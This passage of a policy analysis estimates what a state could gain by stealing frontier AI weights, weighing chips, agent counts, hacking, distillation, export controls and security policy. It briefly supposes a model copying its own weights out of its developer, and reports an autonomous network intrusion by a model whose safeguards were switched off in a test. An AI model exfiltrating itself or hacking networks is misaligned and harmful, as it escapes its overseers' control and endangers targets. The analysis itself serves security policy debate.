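| Chip | Memory | Memory speed per second | Chips to hold 5 TB | Full reads of its memory per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | 1.6 TB | 40 | 12.5 |
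| Ascend 950DT | 144 GB | 4 TB | 35 | 28 |
| H20 | 96 GB | 4 TB | 53 | 42 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB | 36 | 34 |

China has enough chips to hold a few copies of the weights. The 1.5 million H20s that its companies bought lawfully could hold about 28,000 copies if they were used for nothing else. Not every Ascend reaches the speeds in the table, though. Shan and Patel (2026) found in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that Huawei sells the 950 in several grades and pairs its weaker memory with its weaker processors.

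The chips also need memory for the intermediate results that a model keeps for each token it has read or written. At an illustrative 100 kilobytes per token, an agent working with 100,000 tokens of instructions, code and notes takes up 10 gigabytes. Forty chips have 5,120 gigabytes in total, which leaves room for only 12 such agents once the weights are loaded. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced a benchmark of coding agents that work with up to a million tokens, which would take 100 gigabytes per agent.

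Each agent's speed depends on how quickly the chips can read their memory. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 5% of its 671 billion weights for each token. If the hypothetical model uses the same share, the chips must read 250 gigabytes to generate each token for a single agent. Forty 950PRs can read 64 terabytes a second, so they could generate at most about 256 tokens a second for that agent.

When a hundred or more agents share the chips, each token uses a different 5% of the weights, and together they use nearly all of them. The chips must then read almost all 5 terabytes at every step. Forty 950PRs can do that only about 13 times a second, which limits each agent to about 13 tokens a second, however fast the processors are. Spreading the weights over 100 chips raises the limit to 32 tokens a second and leaves about 7.8 terabytes of memory for work in progress.

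### From one copy to thousands of agents

Published benchmarks show the same trade-off between speed and number of users, so a supplier that quotes a high total speed may be describing a slow service. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) compares two results that the industry group MLCommons released in November for Nvidia's 72-chip Vera Rubin rack. With five requests at a time, the rack produced 804 tokens a second in total, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 a second but only 32 for each user, and one user in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first token.

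China has few if any Rubin chips, so the estimate for a thief has to start from chips it does have. Generating a token takes roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each weight the model uses:

tokens per second per chip = (peak speed × utilisation) ÷ (2 × weights used per token)

An Ascend 950 peaks at about 5 × 10^14 operations per second, half as many as an H100. At 10% utilisation, which is within Denain and Wu's range for generating text, it would produce about 100 tokens a second from the hypothetical model. That is enough for three agents at 32 tokens a second each, so the group of 100 chips could run about 300.

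Running 10,000 agents would take about 3,200 chips, equivalent to 1,600 H100s. That is less than 0.1% of the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents inside China. A million agents would take 320,000 chips, equivalent to 160,000 H100s, or 8% of that stock. The 37,000 H100s that could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days could instead run about 230,000 agents.

These numbers could easily be too low. In the MLCommons test, each Rubin chip served about 21 users at that speed, seven times the estimate for an Ascend. The real gap is probably wider, because even the B300, from the generation before Rubin, is about seven times as fast as an Ascend 950, and the tested model was probably smaller than 5 trillion weights. Utilisation of 1%, the bottom of Denain and Wu's wider range, would raise every figure tenfold. Ten thousand agents would still take less than 1% of the chips inside China,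 but a million would take about 80%.

### Why some chips suit a model better

Developers design models for the machines they plan to use. They choose how many weights to use per token and how many bits to give each one, partly to suit the memory of their chips and the links between them. A thief with different chips therefore has to run a model designed for other hardware.

The penalty can be large. In Nvidia's test of V4-Pro, reported by IT之家, a rack of 72 GB300 chips produced 15 times as many tokens per megawatt as a server with eight H200s. The newer chips do only about three and a half times as much arithmetic, so most of the gain must come from elsewhere. An H200 server has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, too little for V4-Pro at one byte per weight, and a model split across servers loses time on the slower links between them. The hypothetical model would need five such servers. Nvidia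 was selling the newer rack and chose the test, so other workloads would probably show a smaller difference.

American companies also keep getting better machines. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports Nvidia's claim that a Vera Rubin rack produces up to 30 times as much per megawatt on agent work as a GB300 rack. This is another best-case figure from a vendor, and output per megawatt matters less than output per chip to a state short of chips. But if American companies' costs fall even a third that fast, they could give each agent far more computing than a thief running the same weights on older hardware could.

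A count of H100-equivalents leaves out most of the effect of memory and the links between chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index for Epoch AI that includes both, along with arithmetic.

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Liao reports in *Huawei's Interconnect Bet* that its CloudMatrix 384 system has 384 Ascend 910Cs and 49.2 terabytes of fast memory. The hypothetical model would take up about a tenth of that memory. The planned Atlas 950 will connect 8,192 chips and have 1,152 terabytes of memory. Somala and Bye point out that Huawei can't link thousands of chips at full speed, so nearby chips exchange data faster than distant ones. A large model would fit easily in an Atlas 950, but it would run well only if engineers kept most of the data traffic between nearby chips.

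### What DeepSeek has reported on Ascend chips

The best public evidence on Chinese hardware comes from DeepSeek, which on 1 December 2026 published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950s. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the system already handles substantial customer traffic. In a two-hour sample, requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second.

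*DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), an article from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, reports that each 950DT chip processes 26,030 input tokens a second, or 929,600 counting those whose results were already stored. The system had stored results for 97.2% of its input, so it had to process only one token in 36. Without them, the input of an average request would have kept a chip busy for 3.8 seconds instead of 0.1. A thief who wanted to run agents with so little chip time would also need the memory to store these results.

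DeepSeek also calculated that each chip earns about 118 yuan (about $17) an hour at off-peak prices. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026) puts this at about a third of what a leading Nvidia chip earns, and infers from the code that the comparison was with a B200 or GB200. An Ascend 950 does arithmetic about a fifth as fast as a B200, but the DT version reads memory half as fast. The earnings ratio falls between these two speed ratios, which suggests that Huawei's chips are better at running models than their H100-equivalents imply.

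Flash is the lighter version of DeepSeek's model, and nobody has published comparable figures for a model of 5 trillion weights on Ascends. DeepSeek also wrote much of this software for its own model design. On 30 September it released Ascend versions of its tools for multiplying matrices, computing attention and moving data between chips. Anyone can reuse them, but a stolen model with a different kind of attention would need new tools. An engineer who works on AI infrastructure told 凤凰网 that adapting software closely to particular chips greatly increases the workload.

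Shan and Patel call Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028, or even 2027. Epoch AI rated the software lower, partly because of DeepSeek's failed R2 training run. Both can be right, because running a model requires far fewer chips to work together than training one, so a state could run a stolen model on hardware that would have been poorly suited to training it.

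The 950DT is the best Ascend chip for running agents, but also the scarcest. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 of them in 2026, which could run about a million agents at three per chip. However, Chinese companies already want these chips for their own customers.

### Hacking needs the fewest chips

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the most relevant test, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts, without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success. The older GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429.

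The test conditions limit how far the result applies to real targets. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, as a thief would want to. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the network had automated defences but no security team watching it, so the test can't show whether the models would have escaped notice. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models access to internal systems from the start, though without passwords. They had no internet access. However, AISI had planted no weak point for them to find, and it regards the result as a minimum for what they can do.

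At $2 an hour, $168 would rent about five H100s for 15.4 hours. OpenAI's prices presumably include a margin, so actual chip use was probably lower. A thief would need more than five chips, though, because a large model wouldn't fit in their memory. A group of 100 Ascends that could hold the hypothetical model and run it at a useful speed could work on many targets at once.

A state could also use its own models, which are cheaper to run. The Decoder, a news site, reports that an AISI hacking test of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A stolen model is worth the trouble only if it can do things that the state's own models can't. Results on Zero Energy suggest that such a gap can open quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt, and about four months later GPT-6.2 Astra never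 failed. Sol belongs to a cheaper line, so its size may explain part of the difference, and AISI thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time. Still, Chinese models trail by four to seven months on hacking tests, and a lead of that length is valuable if a few months of progress can turn failure into reliable success.

### Training a smaller model

A state that wanted wider use could have the stolen model write training examples for a smaller one. Lambert estimated that three Chinese companies collected up to 400 billion tokens from Claude. At 100 tokens a second per chip, about 510 Ascend 950s could write that much in 90 days. Training the smaller model with 10^25 operations would take far more, about 3,700 H100s for 90 days, so the whole project would need about 4,000 H100-equivalents. A developer that started from an existing open model would need fewer.

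### Research and serving a population

Agents that do AI research need chips to run on and chips for their experiments. Running 100,000 agents would take about 16,000 H100-equivalents, but the agents could use many more to train test models. A state short of chips would soon have more ideas than it could test, so a stolen model would speed up its research less than it would at a company with more than a million H100-equivalents.

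Serving a population takes the most chips. If 100 million people each had an agent working for an hour a day, an average of about 4.2 million agents would be running at any moment. They would need about 670,000 H100-equivalents, and more at busy times.

Agent work uses 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request, according to data from the model marketplace OpenRouter that Koparkar cites. A headline carried on *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, puts DeepSeek Harness at 1.54 million daily users and 92 trillion tokens a day, or about 60 million tokens per user. If nearly all of the 92 trillion tokens were input and the system had already stored results for 97% of that input, about 1,150 950DTs running at full load could process them with Flash. Without stored results, it would take about 41,000.

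| Use of the hypothetical model | H100-equivalents | What sets the number |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, with up to 300 agents at once | 50 | Memory to hold the model, and its speed |
| Training a smaller model | 4,000 for 90 days | The smaller model's own training run |
| AI research with 100,000 agents | 16,000, plus experiments | Chips for experiments |
| An hour of agent work a day for 100 million people | 670,000 | Number of users |

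### When ability comes from longer thinking

A model can often give better answers if it spends more computing on each one, for example by reasoning for longer or making several attempts. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that this reduces the value of stolen weights, because the thief has to pay for the extra computing every time. Ord offered a rule of thumb:

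effective orders of magnitude = those of pretraining + 0.7 × those of inference

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Under this rule, a model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference performs about as well as one trained with 10^27. If developers improved their models by using 100 times as much inference, the same chips could run only 1% as many copies. Ord considered a case in which pretraining had stalled at about GPT-4's level. A theft would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-class model, which was falling about fourfold a year. A thief who used the model as widely as its developer did would spend far more than that on running it.

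The rule also gives a rough estimate of how much a chip shortage would weaken a stolen model. If a state attempted as many tasks as an American company but had a tenth of the inference compute for each, the model would perform as if its developer had trained it with a fifth of the compute, a loss of 0.7 orders of magnitude. The state could avoid this loss by attempting a tenth as many tasks, which would be a small sacrifice for a hacking unit but a large one for a public service.

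The argument reverses when developers use inference during training. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The program searched through thousands of possible continuations to choose good moves, then trained its network to choose the same moves without searching, and repeated the process. The weights therefore held the results of the search, and anyone who copied them would have got those results without repeating the computation.

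Developers now do both. Reinforcement learning builds the results of a lot of inference into the weights, and agents then use more inference as they work. Pretraining hasn't stalled either, as OpenAI's recent results show. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a GovAI technical report, predicts that heavier inference at deployment will reduce the value of securing weights only "somewhat". That seems the better reading of the evidence from 2026, since $168 of inference was enough for one of the uses that worry governments most.

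A forum post, *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, argues that if inference is expensive, most terrorist groups could not afford to run a stolen model, and a state with more chips could still outcompete the thief. But it also argues that if developers get more ability from inference and less from size, their models will be smaller and easier to steal, because limits on how much data can leave a network work best against very large files.

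### Reasons to steal weights, and reasons not to

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a quick list of motives, the AI security writer Banerjee starts with two reasons not to steal them. First, a thief couldn't make money by selling access to the model, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs and could respond by releasing a better one. The developer could also identify its own model, for instance by training it to respond to a secret phrase. Second, weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about how the company made it.

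Banerjee thinks the model might reveal more if its developer had trained it on internal documents, because a thief could then ask it about the company's methods. A reader of the post doubted that developers' methods are in the training data. Training on internal documents may matter more for models that companies build for their own engineers, which are also the unreleased ones.

The reasons to steal a model's weights include using the model without its safeguards, for mass surveillance or weapons development, and selling it to another government. Banerjee imagines a price of more than $100 million but doubts that many buyers would pay it while open models are only months behind. A thief might also publish the weights for ideological reasons, although a state would risk a diplomatic crisis by doing so. The model might also copy its own weights out of the company, without a human thief.

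Banerjee gives the most weight to stealing an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. If such a model made research five times as fast, a lagging country could use it to leap ahead. A chip shortage limits this use more than any other except public services, so the state is unlikely to get the full fivefold gain. Even a twofold gain could be worth more to it than everything else on the list, because it would improve every later model.

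### What the weights leave out

A thief who has the weights can run the model and continue training it, for example on documents in another language. Building the next model from scratch requires things that the weights don't contain:

- **Training data.** The weights reflect the text and tasks that the developer used, but nobody can recover the whole collection from them.
- **Code.** Developers write software to train models on tens of thousands of chips without breakdowns, and more software to run them efficiently. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026), a company's account of its own product, reports three times the peak output of vLLM, a widely used free program, on the same chips.
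- **Research methods.** The architecture shows what the developer settled on. It doesn't show the order of the training stages, how the developer graded answers in reinforcement learning, or which experiments failed.
- **Staff knowledge.** Engineers know how to tell that a run is going wrong and what to do about it, and they write down only part of this.
- **The means to train a successor.** Even with everything else on this list, the state would still need the chips for experiments and for the final run.

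Some of these are becoming easier to steal along with the weights. Lohn warned that companies are writing down their staff's knowledge as instructions for AI agents, which makes more of it available to an intruder. Banerjee assumes that anyone able to take the weights has probably also taken many of the developer's algorithmic secrets.

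## Putting the estimate together

A theft is worth the compute it saves, the months it gains and the use the thief can make of the model, minus whatever the thief could have had without stealing. An analyst can estimate this for a particular model in four steps:

1. Estimate the operations in the final training run and convert them into H100s for 90 days. If the state would also have had to repeat the research, divide by the share of research and development spending that goes to final runs.
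2. Work out how long the state would need to train an equal model, using the catch-up formula: months = 12 × ln(G) ÷ (ln(E) + ln(g)). G is the compute gap, E the yearly efficiency factor and g the yearly growth of the state's own training runs.
3. Count the chips inside the country, decide how many the state could spare, and compare that with what each use of the model needs.
4. Subtract what the state could get from open models, purchased access or distillation.

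Export controls affect steps 2 and 3 in opposite directions. They make a theft more valuable by lengthening the time needed to replicate a model, but less valuable by leaving the thief fewer chips to run it.

### Rhodium Group's compute gap

In December 2026 Rhodium Group estimated the gap under two American policies. In the looser scenario, President Trump makes deals with Beijing, and Chinese firms rent American chips through the big American cloud companies. The gap peaks at 7 times in 2027. By 2030 it falls to 5 times, or to 3 if China also expands its own chip production.

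In the stricter scenario, Washington enforces its limits on rented chips and smuggling and withdraws the licences for the H200. The gap doubles from 6 to 12 times in 2027. By 2030 it reaches 17 times if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but falls to 5 times if production grows fast.

Rhodium divides the compute installed in the United States by all the compute available to Chinese firms. The US figure therefore leaves out American companies' data centres in other countries, while the Chinese figure includes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Any chips that Chinese firms rent inside the United States could count in both figures.

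A national ratio also only approximates the gap between two companies that train models. The five largest American developers have about ten times the compute of the five largest Chinese ones, but Parrack estimates that one leading American company has only about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. The national figure has some outside support. Anthropic cites a study in which tighter restrictions would give the United States roughly 11 times the compute of China's AI sector, close to Rhodium's 12.

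### Three cases

Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome may be a muddled path between its two scenarios. The middle case below uses a gap of 9, about the geometric mean of 7 and 12.

The growth rate of Chinese training runs is an assumption. In the loose case they keep growing fourfold a year, near the historical rate for notable models. In the strict case they grow 1.5-fold a year, because Huawei's 2026 output would increase the number of chips inside China by a little under half. In the middle case they double each year.

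The strict case counts 2.9 million H100-equivalents inside China: the 2 million there at the end of 2025 and Huawei's 880,000 from 2026. The loose case adds 500,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, 200,000 H200s, and a million H100-equivalents rented abroad. The smuggling figure is about the same as the amount smuggled in during 2025. The middle case adds half of each of these amounts. The strict figure is somewhat low because it leaves out chips smuggled in 2026, most of which arrived before enforcement tightened.

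By these counts, Chinese firms have 37% less compute under strict enforcement than under loose enforcement. Rhodium's ratio of American to Chinese compute rises from 7 to 12, which implies 42% less if the American stock is the same in both scenarios.

| | Loose | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute gap in 2027 | 7 | 9 | 12 |
| Yearly growth of Chinese training runs | 4-fold | 2-fold | 1.5-fold |
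| H100-equivalents Chinese firms can use | 4.6 million | 3.7 million | 2.9 million |
| H100-equivalents inside China | 3.6 million | 3.2 million | 2.9 million |
| Share of usable chips saved for 90 days, run of 10^26 FLOP | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Share of usable chips saved for 90 days, run of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 12% | 15% | 19% |
| Months gained over replication | 7 | 11 | 14 |
| Agents that a tenth of the chips inside China could run | 2.3 million | 2.0 million | 1.8 million |
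| Share of a service for 100 million people that those agents would cover | 54% | 48% | 43% |

All three cases use an efficiency factor of 6, 35% utilisation in training, and the hypothetical model with 5 trillion weights running on Ascend 950s at 10% utilisation.

The compute saved is small for the country. A training run of 10^26 operations, together with the research behind it, would take 40,000 to 94,000 H100s for a year, which is 1% to 3% of the chips Chinese firms can use. For one large Chinese company with 280,000 to 420,000 H100-equivalents, the same effort would take between a tenth and a third of its chips for a year. Saving compute is therefore a good reason for a company to want the weights and a weaker one for a government that can pool chips, at least until training runs reach the next size up.

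The months gained are worth more to a government. The state also has enough chips to use the weights, since a tenth of its stock would cover hacking, training a smaller model and running 100,000 research agents in every case. Only serving 100 million people would take more than that.

Rhodium's figures for 2030 widen the range of results. With the growth rates above, a theft would gain 4 to 6 months in the loose scenario and about 15 in the strict one if Chinese chip production grows slowly. If production grows fast, the strict scenario ends with the same fivefold gap as a loose one with slow growth, and three years of strict enforcement would have added little to a theft's value. Rhodium likewise concludes that China's chip expansion becomes the dominant variable by the end of the period.

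### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input of the middle case at a time.

| Change to the middle case | Months gained |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| Gap of 7 | 9 |
| Gap of 12 | 12 |
| Gap of 3.5, Parrack's figure for two companies | 6 |
| Efficiency factor of 3 | 15 |
| Efficiency factor of 16 | 8 |
| Chinese training runs stop growing | 15 |
| Chinese training runs grow 4-fold a year | 8 |
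| Distillation cuts the compute needed 4-fold | 4 |

The difference between Rhodium's two gaps, which policymakers in Washington argue about, changes the answer by less than three months because the formula takes the logarithm of the gap. Controls matter more through their effect on how fast the state's training runs grow, since a state whose runs have stopped growing needs over six months longer than one whose runs grow fourfold. Distillation has the largest effect, but its fourfold saving is the least certain number in the table.

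The other two outputs are also uncertain. The compute saved is proportional to the size of the run, which outsiders can misjudge by a factor of two or more. The number of agents depends on utilisation. If that were 1% instead of 10%, a tenth of China's chips would run only about 200,000 agents, which would still be plenty for hacking but would cover only 5% of the public service.

### Checking the months against the measured lag

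Only the loose case resembles the conditions under which the lag has been measured. *America and China*, Dan Wang's essay in Freedom Frequency, puts the American lead at six to nine months and American compute at roughly seven times China's. With a gap of 7 and fourfold growth, the formula gives just over seven months. The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) reports that Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, estimates the lead at about six months. Lohn told Congress's commission that Chinese models have tended to trail by about half a year. The tests of general ability, hacking and private benchmarks put the lag at 3 to 10 months, with seven in the middle.

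The agreement is weaker than it looks, because different assumptions fit the measurements just as well. If the gap is ten, distillation reduces it to 2.5 and Chinese training runs don't grow, the formula gives a lag of six months, which is also consistent with the measurements. The two explanations favor different policies. Chip controls will widen the lag if Chinese developers keep up because their runs are growing, but closing the accounts they use for distillation will do more if distillation is the reason.

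### More months, fewer chips

For hacking, the effect on replication is easily the larger one. A group of 100 Ascends is enough to start, and China would have that many under any version of the controls. Going from the loose case to the strict one nearly doubles the head start without hindering the hackers. The same holds for teaching a smaller model, which takes about 4,000 H100-equivalents.

The comparison is closer for mass use. If the state always spares a tenth of its chips, strict controls cut the number of agents by a fifth but nearly double the months in which they have an advantage. The number of agents multiplied by those months is about 50% higher under strict controls.

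A fixed share may be the wrong assumption, though. Ordinary services and training need a certain number of chips whatever Washington does, so a shortage reduces what is left for the stolen model. If ordinary demand takes 2.5 million H100-equivalents, the loose case leaves 1.1 million for the stolen model and the strict case only 400,000, so strict controls reduce the product of chips and months by a third. The loss of chips and the gain in months balance when ordinary demand takes about 2.1 million. It could well take more than that, because Chinese services for consumers and businesses already use more than half of the country's compute, before any training.

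A state could put the stolen model into services that already run on those chips, which would avoid the problem. But millions of people would then be talking to it, and its developer could recognise it.

Rented chips do little to change this, because they are poorly suited to running a stolen model. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay against the chip controls, argues that no government would allow sensitive security or military work on another country's cloud.

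Even after a successful theft, the United States could deploy far more AI than the state that stole the weights. Parrack estimates that it could deploy roughly nine times as much at equal quality, enough to set several defenders against every attacker. That advantage matters a lot in an economy or a long war, but less against an intruder who needs only one unguarded entrance.

### How fast the advantage decays

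A stolen model is worth most on the day its developer finishes it. Better algorithms and the growth of the state's own training runs together halve the state's remaining compute shortfall every two and a half to four months. The table gives the factor by which the state's available compute would still fall short.

| Months since the developer finished the model | Loose | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
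| 0 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 9 | None | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 12 | None | None | 1.3 |

Delays therefore greatly reduce the thief's gain. If intruders get the weights three months after the developer finishes them, and engineers need two more months to make the model run well on Huawei chips, the gain falls to about two months in the loose case, six in the middle one and nine in the strict one.

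Repeated access avoids most of this loss. Suppose an American company finishes a better model every four months and a state's agents copy each one. In the middle case, the best stolen model would on average be between eight and nine months ahead of what the state could train. A single theft would put the state only a little over two months ahead on average over the same two years, because the advantage would disappear within eleven months. Lasting access is worth nearly four times as much, not counting any training methods the intruders learn.

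So a company that fails to prevent a first theft can still prevent most of the loss if it notices. But copying leaves the original file in place, so the company may not notice the theft.

### What open models take away

The estimate so far compares theft only with training, but a state could also use open-weight models. The best of these are free, mostly Chinese, and about three months behind the frontier on general tests. On that view, a state that steals weights risks a diplomatic crisis to get a model a few months before it could download an equivalent.

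Measured lags address this objection better than the formula does, because they already include everything Chinese developers gain from distillation and copied ideas. For a model the public can't yet use, the second column below adds about three months, which is how far Anthropic's best internal model was ahead of the best one on sale. That allowance is probably generous.

| Use | Months gained from a released model | Months gained from an unreleased model |
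|---|---|---|
| General work | 3 | 6 |
| Hacking | 4 to 7 | 7 to 10 |
| Hard tasks, as measured on private tests | 8 to 10 | 11 to 13 |

The objection is right for general work. Three months would barely be enough time to set up the stolen model, and a state that wants the best released model for translation or reports can buy access to it. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes a network of resellers who illegally sell access to top American models in China.

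Purchased access has limits, as an example from Lohn's testimony shows. A Chinese attacker linked about twenty AI models, each with its own job, and used them against real targets. The tools were ordinary, but the AI could try many approaches. The attack became public because the attacker used Anthropic's models. A hacking unit with its own copy of the weights would have left no such trail with the developer.

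In hacking, a few months can be the whole period that matters. Lohn describes long delays between the release of a software fix and its installation on every machine that needs it. AI shortens the time an attacker needs to turn the fix into an attack on machines that don't have it yet. A state four months ahead of what defenders expect could exploit many such delays.

The objection fails most clearly for unreleased models. Nobody can download, rent or distil them, so the only alternative to theft is waiting. The Cipher Brief adds that Chinese hackers who targeted internal models could know more about advanced American AI than American national security officials do.

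Lohn testified that AI companies hold a backlog of thousands of newly discovered software flaws, more than maintainers can fix. That list might be worth more to a hacking unit than any model, and a thief would need no AI chips to use it.

### A model that speeds up AI research

The estimate so far treats a stolen model as a fixed asset that loses value, but a model that does AI research could help its thief build the next one. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) argues that the theft of a superhuman AI researcher would erase the American advantage at the worst possible moment.

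The catch-up formula gives a rough estimate of how much time the state would save if a stolen model sped up its algorithmic progress. In the middle case, progress a quarter faster would cut the wait for each later model from about eleven months to nine, and progress twice as fast would cut it to six. Unlike the head start from a single stolen model, this gain would recur with each later model.

Research speed also depends on chips. Parrack guesses that 3.5 times as much compute makes a company's research about 1.9 times as fast at equal model quality, which implies that research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute. With Rhodium's compute gaps, American research would then be 2.6 times as fast as Chinese research in the loose case and 3.5 times as fast in the strict one, even if both sides had the same model. A theft would stop better AI researchers from widening the gap, but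 the part of the gap due to chips would remain.

Every number in that calculation is uncertain. Public measurements cover individual research tasks, such as writing code, but not how much faster a whole programme goes. They also cover companies with plenty of chips, and a state that is short of them might gain much less. Rhodium describes AI's role in building AI as a spectrum and says that models can't yet build their successors without people. It leaves open whether models that could do so would give the leader a decisive advantage or have a more gradual effect. The months in the tables are a fair guide if the effect is gradual, but if the advantage is decisive, a theft just before then could matter more than everything else in the estimate.

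### What each side concludes for policy

The estimate best supports treating chip controls and weight security as complements. Moving from the loose case to the strict one delays replication by about six months, but a single theft of a new model cancels that delay for that model. Tighter controls also nearly double the head start that good security protects. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can take most of it overnight by stealing weights or methods, or by distillation. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) assumes that "any single point of control will be circumvented". It proposes layers of control, such as limits on training compute, checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud, and restrictions on which queries people can run, because evading all of them at once is much harder.

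Supporters can overstate what this combination would achieve. Anthropic argues that tighter chip rules and a crackdown on distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The strict case gives 14 months. With the same efficiency and growth rates, a 24-month lead would require an 81-fold gap, far above Rhodium's highest figure of 17. A 17-fold gap would produce a lead of nearly two years only if Chinese developers' efficiency improved threefold a year instead of sixfold. That would require American companies to keep most of their methods secret, with better security for the methods as well as the weights.

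The best reply to the complementary view is that the United States has the controls but not the security. Harjas concludes that America should not let companies push the frontier until they can withstand state hackers. Parrack reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, arguing that slowing down would give the companies time to become secure while the American advantage in compute remained. But a slower pace is certain to give up some months of the lead to avoid losing more to theft, and the United States can accept that loss only if the compute gap holds. The gap shrinks under Rhodium's looser scenario.

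Opponents of the controls draw the opposite conclusion from the same calculation. They argue that if a shortage makes stolen weights more valuable, the controls encourage theft. The Cairo Review's essay warns that a government which believes its rival is close to a decisive advantage might launch cyber or physical attacks on data centres, or move against Taiwan.

The incentive to steal weights is real, but lifting the chip controls would not remove it. Chinese hackers were taking American secrets long before the controls. Lohn dates the Titan Rain intrusions to more than twenty years ago and Operation Aurora, which stole intellectual property from American technology companies, to 2009. Without strict controls, a theft would still gain the state about seven months, which is enough for hacking, and the state would have more chips for everything else. The risk of a physical attack is harder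 to address because it depends on fear, which the estimate does not include. Better security against theft may even raise that risk, because a government that can copy a model has less reason to destroy the data centre that made it.

A state can gain from American AI without stealing weights, through open models, resellers and distillation, and strong security slows research. Security can still be worthwhile if it makes theft sufficiently less likely. If security measures delay a developer by one month and a theft would advance a rival by eleven, the rough break-even is a cut of about 9 percentage points in the chance of theft. For a released model with a three-month lead, it is about 33 points. That supports spending heavily to protect companies' internal models, methods and lists of unfixed flaws, and much less to protect weights whose equivalent the public will soon be able to download.

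The calculation measures the loss to the United States, and an AI company bears only part of it. Lohn therefore proposes specific federal security standards for companies whose computing budget exceeds a threshold or whose revenue exceeds $500 million, which could afford to meet them. He suggests that if Congress won't act, the cybersecurity agency CISA might issue directives to AI companies, as the Transportation Security Administration has done for pipelines and railways. The Cipher Brief's piece calls for the intelligence agencies to give developers classified warnings about who is targeting them.

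Lohn would also make public support conditional on protecting the technology. AI companies want energy, water, loan guarantees and lighter regulation for their data centres, and he argues that Congress should not grant these while the benefits can leak to China.
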